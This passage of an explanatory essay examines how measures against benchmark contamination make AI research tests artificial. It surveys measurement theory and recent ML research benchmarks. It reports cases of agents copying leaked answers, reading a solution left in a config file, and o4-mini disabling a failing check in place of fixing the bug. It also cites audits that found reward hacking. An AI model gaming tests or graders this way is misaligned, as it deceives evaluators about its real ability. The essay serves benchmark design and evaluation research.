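# How Contamination-Proofing Makes Machine Learning Research Tasks Artificial

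## Why test builders avoid known problems, and what that changes

In machine learning, programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Machine learning research is the search for better ways to do this, including new training methods, new model designs, and explanations of why a method works or fails. AI developers, universities and government institutes now build tests of how much of this research an AI system can do by itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on AI systems taking over AI research, but that there is little evidence on whether they can.

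If a research question has a known answer, somebody has usually written it down, and AI systems learn from a very large share of what people write. Test builders therefore try hard to set tasks whose answers no system could have seen, and the resulting tasks often look rather unlike research.

### What a research agent does

A language model is a program that learned to produce text and code from a very large amount of both. An agent is a language model that runs code, uses tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. At each step, the model writes its reasoning about what to do next, then takes an action, such as editing a file, launching a training run or sending a query to a search engine. The computer returns an observation, such as an error message, a table of scores or a web page. All of this is added to the record that the model reads before its next step,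 and the loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of time or money.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and the system, not a human, picks the next action within that stage. The stages are generating ideas, reviewing literature, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, drafting a manuscript and reviewing it. This definition includes a program that only proposes hypotheses but excludes a chat in which a person chooses every step.

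Builders test an agent by giving it a written task, starting files, tools and a budget, and a grader scores the agent's final output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks.

### How answers leak

Contamination is a model's exposure to a task's solution, in training or by looking it up during the test.

The older worry is contamination through training. Developers train models on text and code from the public web, and many benchmarks take their tasks from there too. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the fix a human programmer wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt contained only a task's identifier, but the model reproduced details of the bug report and the fix word for word, including the line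 numbers. OpenAI compares this to giving students the exam questions and solutions in advance: they may not memorize the answers, but they will certainly do better than students who never saw them.

The other route to contamination is web search during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* and gave a clear example. An agent from the search company Perplexity was working on a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. It found a copy of the benchmark, with answers, that a third party had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The agent compared the listed answer with its own, which was wrong, and submitted the listed answer.

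Some leaks are less blatant. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of severity. In the mildest, a search returns pages that only identify the benchmark. In the next, the agent reads the question, or the passage its writer took it from, but not the answer. In the worst, the question and answer are on the same page.

An agent can also find a solution without going online. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed logs of its own tests in 2025 and found that agents had read a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI also points out that look-up contamination can affect tasks newer than the model, even though training contamination can't.

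Rules against looking up answers cause more difficulty in tests of research than in tests of bug fixing. CAISI considers a look-up improper if it gives the agent information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. A programmer cannot copy a fix from a future version of the software, so an agent that does so has plainly cheated. But a researcher who searches the literature and finds that another group has already solved the problem has done the job well, and has perhaps saved several months. In a test, the same search ruins the measurement. Test builders who forbid it will find it hard to avoid forbidding some ordinary scholarship too.

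### Ways to keep a task clean

A task is contamination-proof if its design ensures that no solution could have been in the training data and that the agent can't find one during the test. Test builders have several ways to achieve this and usually combine them.

One way to avoid known problems is to use work newer than the model's training data. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took conference papers from 2025, kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and comparison methods, and removed the new method it proposed. The agent has to come up with its own. Because the agent could have found the papers online, the builders also limited its searches to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses. This protection may not last. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes how the contents of a fixed benchmark enter models'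 stored knowledge over successive generations, so next year's models may have already learned a task that is new to this year's.

Unpublished work is safer than published work because only the people who found the answer have it. A builder can also invent a problem that has no published solution, for example by generating data from a made-up rule and asking the agent to design a model that learns the rule. The result is often a toy domain, which is a small or invented setting, frequently with synthetic data, that stands in for a real research problem.

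Builders who invent a new task, however, must make sure it is possible. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend supplying an automatic solver that demonstrates this. Such a solver is one form of reference solution, a worked answer that test builders make or hold to show that a task can be done and to set the score scale. Zhu and colleagues ask builders to isolate the agent completely from the reference solution.

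Builders can also keep the task private. OpenAI favors tasks that domain experts write privately, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. For public tasks, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive snippets of text that let developers spot a benchmark and filter it out of their training data. None of these measures is fully reliable. Han and colleagues note that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an open copy, deliberately or by accident. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch, since outsiders cannot inspect the task.

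Finally, builders restrict the internet by blocking it entirely, blocking particular sites, or allowing only particular sites. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests permit software installation and access to a short list of approved domains. It chose these rules after finding that agents had used the web mostly to install software packages, and sometimes to read documentation. Filters can block harmless reading and still miss pages they should block. The date filter that Han and colleagues used relies on information attached to each web page, so a page without that information can get through. Wang and colleagues found benchmark questions recirculating on forums, exam-preparation sites and question banks, which are too many places for a short blocklist to cover.

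Most of these tasks also use clean scoring, meaning that a fixed metric or test grades the result automatically and no human judges it as a whole. Builders use clean scoring because it is cheap, repeatable and comparable across models, though it does not prevent contamination. It suits contamination-proof tasks especially well because an invented or secret problem has no community of specialists who could say whether an answer is interesting, but an answer can always be scored against a reference solution.

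Clean scoring is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without doing the intended work. CAISI calls this grader gaming. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. This differs from contamination because the agent has not seen a solution, but it gives builders another reason to narrow a task until the grader is hard to fool.

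### An ordinary machine learning project

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to handle long documents with less computation. Attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others, uses the most computation, and "sparse" attention reduces it by skipping most pairs of words.

The researcher starts by reading papers on the many sparse schemes others have tried, to learn which worked, at what model size, and against what alternatives. The reading leads to a question, which may differ from the one the researcher began with. Perhaps compute turns out to matter less than the model's tendency to lose facts from the middle of a document. The researcher then has to fit the new idea into the team's large body of code, which was written for several purposes by several people, some of whom have left.

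The first experiment runs without an error message but scores below the old method. The researcher has to work out whether the idea is bad or the implementation has a mistake. A second run on different data looks better, a third does not, and a larger run would use a lot of computing time that colleagues also want. At some point the researcher has to decide whether to continue. If the method does work, the researcher still has to convince other people, which may mean writing a memo for the team, arguing over whether to use the method in the next big model, and perhaps getting a paper past skeptical reviewers.

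This project is made up, but its pieces come from researchers' descriptions of their work. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Another said that bugs that raise no error but give mathematically wrong results are very hard to find. Planning and forming hypotheses were vital but seemed to take relatively little time, while coding and debugging took a lot, even for senior people. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers said more labor would help with catching subtle bugs and stopping some experiments earlier, among other things.

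Work at a large AI company is even broader. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including monitoring training runs for problems and keeping computer clusters running. It also mentions coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. Messiness means features like these, including unclear goals, unfinished files, earlier decisions, slow feedback, and anything else in real work that tests tend to remove.

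### What each precaution may take away

Artificiality is any difference between a test task and the real research work it stands for. Representativeness is how closely a whole test's mix of tasks and working conditions matches that of real research. Each precaution against contamination adds artificiality and reduces representativeness in its own way.

| Precaution | What it may remove |
|---|---|
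| Cutting off or filtering the internet | Literature, documentation, any check on whether an idea is new |
| Inventing a problem | Real data, earlier work on the question, a reason to care about the answer |
| Preparing a reference solution | Doubt about whether a good answer exists |
| Hiding the method of a recent paper | The choice of question, and the half-finished code that surrounded it |
| Keeping the task private | Surrounding context that would give the task away, and scrutiny from outside |
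| Scoring by a fixed metric | Human judgment of the result |

How much literature the agent loses depends on how the builder hides the answer. A full block hides every paper to hide the one with the answer, leaving the agent with only what its model retained from training. A date filter like ResearchGym's removes less, since the agent can still read most of what the original researchers could have read when they began. Zhu and colleagues call a task valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability the test is meant to measure. A leaked answer violates this standard by letting agents without the ability pass, and an overly strict block may violate it by failing an agent that could do the research with access to the literature.

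Test builders also remove doubt about whether a good answer exists, which is easier to overlook. A task with a reference solution has guaranteed feasibility, meaning that its builders know a good answer exists before they set the task. For the researcher with the sparse attention idea, a week of flat results is evidence that there may be nothing to find, but in a test with guaranteed feasibility, it can only mean that the agent has not found a good answer yet. Using recent papers instead of invented problems does not remove this guarantee, since a paper proposing a method is normally written because the method worked.

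To hide a paper's method, test builders have to go through its code and delete every trace of it. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked by hand that their starting files ran and contained no hint of the solution. Both checks are necessary for a fair test, but they also produce a tidier workspace than most researchers inherit.

Research also involves judging the result. A metric can show that accuracy rose by two points, but researchers would ask whether the comparison was fair, whether the gain would hold on a larger model, and whether it matters. Kirgis and colleagues add that agents cannot do certain parts of research by optimizing a metric: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed and starting over.

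Tests would be somewhat artificial even without the contamination problem. Builders also shrink tasks so that other groups can afford to run them, and freeze the software environment so that scores stay comparable from year to year.

A clean task also doesn't have to be very artificial. Kirgis and colleagues use shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the real question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade all of the agent's work. The agent can use the open web because the paper's findings are not on it. The task is still somewhat artificial because someone else chose the question, and the graders know that an agent wrote the paper they are grading and may prefer their own approach. The larger problem is scale, because every task needs an unpublished paper, authors willing to share their question, and days of their time for grading.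 Kirgis and colleagues could manage only two.

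## Measurement theory: when an artificial task misleads

Shadow evaluations are expensive, so most evidence on AI research ability will probably keep coming from artificial tasks. Psychologists had the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. They wanted to know how people remember, perceive and judge in everyday life, but mostly had to use quizzes, puzzles and inkblots. Much of what they learned about when such tests mislead applies to AI agents too.

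Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. If an agent improves a small model's accuracy on nine out of ten invented tasks, that result may be good evidence that the agent can tune a training script but poor evidence that it can do research. We therefore need to specify the claim a benchmark is supposed to support before we can judge whether it is valid.

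### Too narrow and too broad

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure. Messick describes two threats to validity and thinks both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test omits important parts of the ability. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. If a history exam uses needlessly difficult prose, poor readers will score lower than their knowledge of history deserves. Contamination raises scores, just as a musician will score too high on a sight-reading test if they have already practiced the piece.

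Underrepresentation can also lower scores. Messick warns against low scores that arise because the test lacks something that would have let people show their competence. A ban on literature can cause such a low score for an agent that is good at finding the right paper. It also adds irrelevant difficulty, since the agent may have to remember how a software library works, which any programmer would look up.

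Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader ability called mathematical power. Similarly, literature search is irrelevant to the ability to invent a method unaided but part of the ability to solve a research team's problem. Test builders who block access to the literature have in effect chosen to measure the first ability, but readers who want to know how much research AI could take over need a measure of the second.

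### Sampling situations as well as subjects

Messick also notes that realistic tasks take so long that testers can only give a few, which makes it hard to cover the whole ability. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, had already complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but took almost no care in sampling situations. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, 274 judges looked at pictures of just 12 children. With so many judges, the study could establish how people see those 12 faces, but not how well they judge faces in general. Brunswik thought sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations.

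The same mistake can make a result look more certain than it is. Brunswik discusses an inkblot study with 586 subjects and 10 examiners, which reported that the examiner's sex affected the results. The study calculated statistical significance using a sample size of 586, but the sample size for a claim about examiners was 10. Similarly, running an agent fifty times on each of six tasks produces 300 scores, which can give a precise estimate of performance on those tasks, but the sample size for a claim about machine learning research is six.

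Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which the experimenter draws situations from the environment that the conclusion is about, so that features occur as often and in the same combinations as they do in life. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe his own attempt at this in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day and stopped her at random moments, 180 times in all, to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In an equivalent test of AI, experimenters would interrupt researchers at random moments in their working week and give the agent whatever they were working on.

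Dhami and colleagues also looked for evidence that any of this affects results. The clearest evidence comes from research on overconfidence, where psychologists had often found that people are surer of their answers to general-knowledge questions than they should be. In a 1991 experiment, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting compared a set of questions picked in the usual way with a set about randomly drawn pairs of German cities. Participants got 52.9% of the picked questions right, with an average confidence of 66.7%. They got 71.7% of the random ones right, with an average confidence of 70.8%. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, with overconfidence close to zero on representative questions. The apparent bias in human reasoning therefore came largely from how experimenters chose their questions.

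Other evidence is less consistent, showing that artificiality can change a result but not that it always does. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in realistic and unrealistic cases. Six reported a difference and three did not. In one of the six, livestock experts rating the breeding quality of pigs seemed to use nine or more traits for invented pigs described on paper, but fewer than three for real pigs shown in photographs.

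Representative design is also hard to carry out, because experimenters have to define the population of situations before they can sample from it. Brunswik admitted that he had not done so precisely in his own study. For machine learning research, the population could be the projects of doctoral students, a year's conference papers, or everything the staff of a large AI company do in a month, and these would give quite different tests. Even Brunswik's followers took shortcuts. Of 42 studies in his tradition that used hypothetical cases, 33 crossed every feature with every other, whether or not the combinations occur in reality.

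Brunswik also objected to drawing test items from existing tests, since this passes on the biases of whoever wrote them. Contamination-proofing introduces a different bias, because accepting only problems without a published answer excludes most of the problems that researchers found interesting enough to solve and write up.

### Claims that do not need resemblance

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that experiments do not always need to resemble life. In his view, critics who call a laboratory study artificial often assume, wrongly, that its results are meant to generalize beyond the laboratory. An experiment may instead test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

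Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, goes further and argues that resemblance to the phenomenon can make evidence less useful for choosing between explanations. Suppose a freeway is wet, either because it rained or because someone washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet freeway more than wet leaves at the top of a tall tree do, but both explanations can account for wet streets. Washing the road would not wet the leaves, so they are better evidence.

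Artificial tasks are better than published problems for testing the claim that agents only retrieve known solutions. An agent that does well on a problem from the published literature may have worked out the method or remembered it. Another published problem would look more like real research, but it would leave the same ambiguity. If the problem rests on a rule that the test builder has just invented, the agent can't have remembered that rule.

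Claims that an agent can do something are similar. If an agent even once devises a training method that it could not have seen, then agents can devise training methods. The task has to be free of contamination, but it doesn't have to be typical of research. A claim that one model beats another on a particular set of tasks doesn't require typical tasks either, as long as nobody turns it into a claim about which model is the better researcher.

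Tasks need to resemble real research if they are used to support claims about how often agents would succeed in real projects or how much they would speed up a laboratory. Chow contrasts theory-testing with agricultural experiments, in which researchers try a fertilizer on a test plot to learn what it will do on farms. If the plot's soil is unusual, the result may not carry over. Forecasts of automated AI research are like the fertilizer trial because they also use test results to predict what will happen in real settings.

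Claims that agents *cannot* do research also require the task to resemble real research. An agent that fails when the literature is blocked might have succeeded with access to it. This matters to anyone who takes a low score as reassurance that AI research is still far from automated.

Mook also argued that artificiality can sometimes make a generalization stronger, and defenders of artificial tasks could use this argument. For example, an agent that finds a good method without access to any papers should do at least as well with them. This inference is reasonable if the missing papers are the only difference from real work. But the same task may also help the agent by providing tidy code, a fixed metric and a guarantee that a good answer exists. The argument works only if every artificial feature makes the task harder, or if the helpful features have too little effect to matter.

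### Recent audits of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have recently taken up some of these ideas. Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity, which means that a passing grade indicates success. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws of each kind in seven. One benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests and includes some impossible ones, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Benchmark builders who include unsolvable problems therefore need a way to distinguish an agent that recognized the impossibility from one that never tried.

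Flaws can also lower scores. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some agents couldn't finish because of limits on how often they could send requests. Zhu and colleagues estimate that flaws can raise or lower an agent's score by up to 100% in relative terms.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, focus on scores that are too high. They hold that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success on the test required that ability. They measure violations by subtracting the score an agent gets without a shortcut from the score it gets with one. In one task, an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The task description pointed to a publicly documented best design with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that design and received the full score of 1.0, with no sign in the record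 that it had searched for a design itself.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These differences are large, but they come only from cases where a shortcut existed and a comparison was possible, so they can't be used to estimate how inflated benchmark scores are on average.

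They also observe that each step toward realism gives agents new ways to avoid the intended work, because realistic settings have more files, tools and feedback. This is a good argument for contamination-proofing. But their standard concerns only whether the agent needed the ability the builder meant to test. A puzzle in a toy domain could meet that standard and still be weak evidence about an agent's ability to do research.

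### The bias of a score

With a little algebra, one can separate the ways in which a score may differ from real ability. Divide research into activities, such as implementing a method or judging a result, and number them with *k*. Then define four quantities for each activity:

- wₖ is its share of real research.
- pₖ is the agent's success rate at it under real working conditions.
- vₖ is its share of the test.
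- dₖ is the change in the success rate caused by the conditions of the test.

The shares wₖ add up to 1, and so do the shares vₖ. The agent's real ability is its average success rate, weighted by the real shares:

Reality = Σ wₖpₖ

The test score uses the test's shares and the altered success rates:

Test = Σ vₖ(pₖ + dₖ) = Σ vₖpₖ + Σ vₖdₖ

Subtracting the first from the second and grouping the terms that contain pₖ gives the bias:

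Test − Reality = Σ (vₖ − wₖ)pₖ + Σ vₖdₖ

The first sum is the coverage error, which comes from testing a different mix of activities than real research contains. It is positive if the test gives too much weight to what the agent does well. It is zero if the mix matches real research or if the agent is equally good at everything.

The second sum is the condition error, which comes from changing how an activity is done. A literature ban usually makes dₖ negative, while tidy starting files or a leaked answer make it positive.

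The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose research consists of choosing an approach based on the literature, implementing it, and judging whether the results are sound and worth pursuing.

| Activity | Success rate in real work (pₖ) | Share of real research (wₖ) | Share of test (vₖ) | Effect of literature ban (dₖ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Literature-based choice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
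| Judgment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | not tested |

The agent's real ability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52. Without a literature ban, its test score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. The coverage error is therefore +0.26, mostly because the test gives implementation too much weight and judgment none.

When the builders ban literature, they add a condition error of 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.11, and the score falls to 0.67. The score is still 0.15 too high, though someone who compared the two scores might conclude that the ban makes the test unfair to the agent, which in a sense it does. The two errors would cancel only if the ban cut the success rate in implementation from 0.8 to about 0.53.

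The answer also depends on what "share of real research" means. Messick allows testers to weight activities by what people actually do, or by what distinguishes experts from everyone else. The planning that Owen's researchers called vital would weigh little if we counted hours. Suppose the real shares, counted in hours, are 0.7 for implementation, 0.2 for literature-based choice and 0.1 for judgment. The agent's real ability is then 0.70, and the same test score of 0.67 is slightly too low. People who weight the activities differently could therefore disagree about whether the test overstates the agent's ability, even if they agree about everything the agent did.

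The formula also averages success rates across separate research activities, although a real project often needs all of them to go well. If each project requires one success at each of the three activities, and these successes are independent, the agent completes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 10%, of projects. A test that leaves out judgment, because its builders have already chosen a sensible question and metric, would show 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. With the literature ban, it would show 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, still nearly three times the rate for whole projects.

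In practice, the hardest number to find is the success rate for an activity that the test omits. More testing with the same tasks cannot reveal that this agent's judgment succeeds only 20% of the time. Each activity's share of real research work also has to come from outside the test, for instance from surveys of what researchers do.

### Comparisons with humans

Some builders give the same tasks to human experts under the same rules and report the agent's performance relative to theirs. One might hope that this cancels out the effects of the artificial conditions. Brunswik drew a related distinction between predicting someone's rank among other test-takers, which ordinary test validity allows, and predicting their absolute score on new tasks, which requires a proper sample of situations.

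But the effects of the conditions cancel out only if they are the same for humans and AI agents. Messick considers irrelevant difficulty that differs between groups a major source of bias in testing, and these two groups differ greatly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent and a human expert both succeed at 80% of implementation tasks in real work, and that a literature ban lowers the agent's rate to 70%. The agent then appears better than the human if the ban lowers the human's rate to 60%, but worse if the human's rate drops only to 75%. Either could happen. A language model has been trained on far more papers than any person has read, so the ban may hurt the human more. But a specialist may remember the few papers that matter, while the agent struggles with a software package released after its training.

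Write hₖ for the human's success rate in real work and eₖ for the change that the test's conditions cause in it. The error in the measured gap between agent and human is then:

Σ (vₖ − wₖ)(pₖ − hₖ) + Σ vₖ(dₖ − eₖ)

The second sum covers the case just described. The first matters because testing humans does not fix a test's coverage. For example, a human might match the agent from the table at implementation and literature-based choice but succeed at judgment 60% of the time instead of 20%. With the original shares, the human's real ability is 0.68 and the agent's is 0.52, yet both score 0.78 on the test without the ban.

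## What published benchmarks leave out of research

Estimating a test's coverage error requires knowing which research activities the test omits. The builders of research benchmarks are fairly open about this in their papers, where they describe which problems they rejected, what they deleted from the code and which tools they switched off, and often explain why.

Seven benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 were designed to be closer to research than older tests of machine learning engineering. In most of them, the agent has to beat a baseline, an existing method that the builders chose as a starting point.

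### Where the problems come from

The most common way to make a task is to take a published paper and remove its answer. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. An automatic filter discarded surveys, theory and analysis, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics processor (GPU) memory. The researchers picked five of the remaining 90 papers by hand. The benchmark has 39 sub-tasks, but most repeat one of the five problems on another dataset or in another setting.

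Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the 20 tasks in *InnovatorBench* from 14 papers, nearly all about language models. They deleted each paper's main idea and the edit history from its code, and kept the rest working. An agent might have to filter training data, for example, or design the reward that a model receives during training. They wanted results that they could reproduce and that an agent could improve substantially within two days.

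*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks from 17 papers, selected from about 100 drafts. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric. The agent gets no starting code.

Benchmarks also take tasks from competitions. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven that machine learning conferences ran between 2022 and 2024, including one on predicting rainfall from satellite data and another on making a model forget part of its training data. It excludes competitions that had qualitative judging, missing data or code, or problems that newer models had made easy.

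*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set, with 140 tasks. In each task, the agent has to improve a single component of a machine learning system, such as the optimizer, which adjusts a model's parameters during training. The improvement must hold up in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The benchmark combines the scores from these settings with a geometric mean, so a method that fails in one setting scores badly even if it does very well in the others. This makes it harder to pass off tuning for one dataset as a new method.

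*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) started from public code for eight basic problems, including fairness, privacy and learning from few examples. It has since grown to 18 tasks, according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests the narrower skill of turning a new idea from a 2024 or 2025 paper into working code. The model doesn't need an idea of its own, so the table below covers only the other six.

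| | MLRC-Bench | ResearchGym | InnovatorBench | MLS-Bench | AIRS-Bench | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the problem** | 7 conference competitions | 5 papers from 2025 | 14 papers | 140 recognized research questions | 17 papers | 8 basic problems |
| **Protection against contamination** | Winners' code may be unpublished; builders plan to add new competitions | Recent papers; 160 blocked addresses | Main idea and edit history deleted | Best known methods supplied; web search off | Published method and score withheld | None named |
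| **Literature or web access** | Optional summary of human ideas | Literature and web search, up to October 2024 | Off, except in two data-related areas | Off in main tests | Internet allowed for data and pretrained models | No rule stated |
| **Starting code** | Tidied code with a simple baseline | Paper's code without its method | Paper's code without its main idea | Full code for at least three strong methods | None | Public code with a classic baseline |
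| **Reference solution** | Top human entry | Paper's method, hidden | Paper's method, hidden | Best supplied method, visible | Best published result, hidden | None beyond the baseline |
| **Compute and time** | One GPU; usually 5 hours | One GPU; 12 to 24 hours | Servers with eight GPUs; 2 to 36 hours | 20 actions, including 3 test runs | One GPU; 24 hours | 100 steps; baseline runs within 2 hours |
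| **Scoring** | Share of gap between baseline and top human closed | Ratio to paper's score | Baseline near 0, reference near 80 | Worst supplied method 0, best 50 on each metric | Worst run 0, best published result 1 | Best test result, compared with baseline |

### How well the answers are protected

The protections in the table vary a lot in strength. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if the winners' code is not public, most academic competitions require top teams to submit reports on their solutions. They suspect that OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on rainfall prediction because similar solutions are easy to find online. In their comparison of benchmarks, Garikaparthi and colleagues do not credit either MLRC-Bench or ResearchCodeBench with being free of contamination.

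Lupidi and colleagues accepted published results from as early as 2020 for the tasks they call uncontaminated. A model trained in 2025 could easily have read about the methods behind those results, so withholding the methods during the test doesn't rule out contamination. FML-bench is more exposed to this problem. One of its tasks is to improve on a 2017 method for learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, using images of handwritten digits. Researchers have published better methods since, and an agent could remember one.

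Lyu and colleagues instead give the agent the strongest known methods they could reproduce. Remembering one of these methods is then unlikely to help, since the agent has to beat it. This seems better than hiding the answer, because it protects the test by adding information. It still makes the task artificial, because a researcher would have to find those methods, work out which were strongest and get their code to run, and the agent doesn't. Lyu and colleagues also switch off web search, since a newer method could be online.

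### Headline scores

On MLRC-Bench, the best agent used gemini-exp-1206, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. The agent closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry, counting its best of eight attempts at each task. Most of this came from rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1% of the gap. It averaged only 3.7% on the other six tasks.

These results are from early 2025, and newer ones are scarce. The conference version of *MLRC-Bench*, from late 2025, gives the same 9.3% figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's data page, *MLRC-Bench*, covers seven agents, the same number as the original paper. The 9.3% figure therefore doesn't show what agents could do on these competitions in late 2026.

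ResearchGym's main agent used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful run, the problem was to explain a model's predictions about time series, and the agent also outscored the method from the original paper, a 2025 ICML Spotlight.

That success was mixed. The main sub-task has two versions of its metric. The agent scored 0.589 against the paper's 0.463 on one, but only 0.525 on the other, below even the baseline's 0.573. Averaging the two puts the agent about 7% ahead of the paper. The scale can also mislead when the agent scores below the paper. On a different problem, the agent's best run reached 94% of the paper's score but was still worse than the baseline it started from.

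Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two commercial coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 62% of the papers' scores. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 24%, with a zero wherever the agent produced no valid result.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came first on InnovatorBench with a score of 24.01, and GPT-5 scored 12.04. Both models are from 2025. The papers' own solutions score about 80 on the same scale.

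On MLS-Bench, newer models score closer to humans. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, averaged 36.0, while the best human methods averaged 42.6. The human average is below 50 because different methods win on different metrics and settings. The agent scored higher than the human methods in two of the twelve research areas, robotics (45.6 to 41.7) and optimization and theory (50.1 to 41.3).

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents for their February 2026 paper, using mostly small or older models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On 4 of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the best published result. Some of those published results were not very hard to beat. In a task on forecasting ride demand, the published score came from a general forecasting model not trained on that dataset, whereas the agent trained its model on it.

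Hua and colleagues tested more than 30 models in 2025, and even the best wrote less than 40% of the required code correctly. The strongest combination on FML-bench in February 2026 was The AI Scientist, a program that automates research, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had the best result on four of the eight tasks. In the later comparison on 18 tasks, the leading agents differed little relative to the random variation between runs.

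### What almost none of them include

In all of these benchmarks, someone other than the agent has chosen the question. One InnovatorBench task comes from a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The agent reads in the task description that such training often suffers from "entropy collapse", meaning that the model's outputs become too predictable early on, and is asked for a new strategy to prevent it. In an ordinary project, a researcher would first have to notice that the outputs had become too predictable and decide that this was the problem to fix.

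The agent doesn't decide how to measure success either. The builders fix the metric and usually lock the scoring code. In MLRC-Bench, for example, the agent has no permission to edit the scoring file. Researchers often find that their metric misses what they care about, and they change it or add another.

The benchmarks also leave out explanation. An agent can score well by finding a change that works, even if it can't explain why. Garikaparthi and colleagues excluded theoretical, analytical and proof-based papers. MLS-Bench has an area called "optimization and theory", but the agent still earns its score there through code and metrics. None of the scoring systems in the table gives credit for showing convincingly that a promising idea does not work.

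The benchmarks' code is also cleaner than most researchers' code. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each competition's files into one standard layout, so that a single command runs an experiment. Agents in MLS-Bench can edit only the code for the component in question. Zou and colleagues keep more of the mess by using public code, with its varied scripts and several stages of training, but they suggest which files to change.

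None of the six benchmarks in the table scores how well the agent explains its work to colleagues, persuades a team to adopt a method, or decides which of several projects should get the next week of computing time. They also don't include coordinating several projects at once, which is one of the tasks in Epoch AI's inventory.

Some benchmarks include research activities that others often omit. ResearchGym lets agents search the literature, and InnovatorBench has them build datasets and manage training runs that last many hours, sometimes on several machines. These additions improve coverage, but no single benchmark has all of them.

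### Contamination, grading or cost

If no model had ever seen a solution to any of these tasks and no agent could look one up, benchmark builders could drop every precaution that exists only to hide answers. Any part of research that the benchmarks still left out would be missing for another reason.

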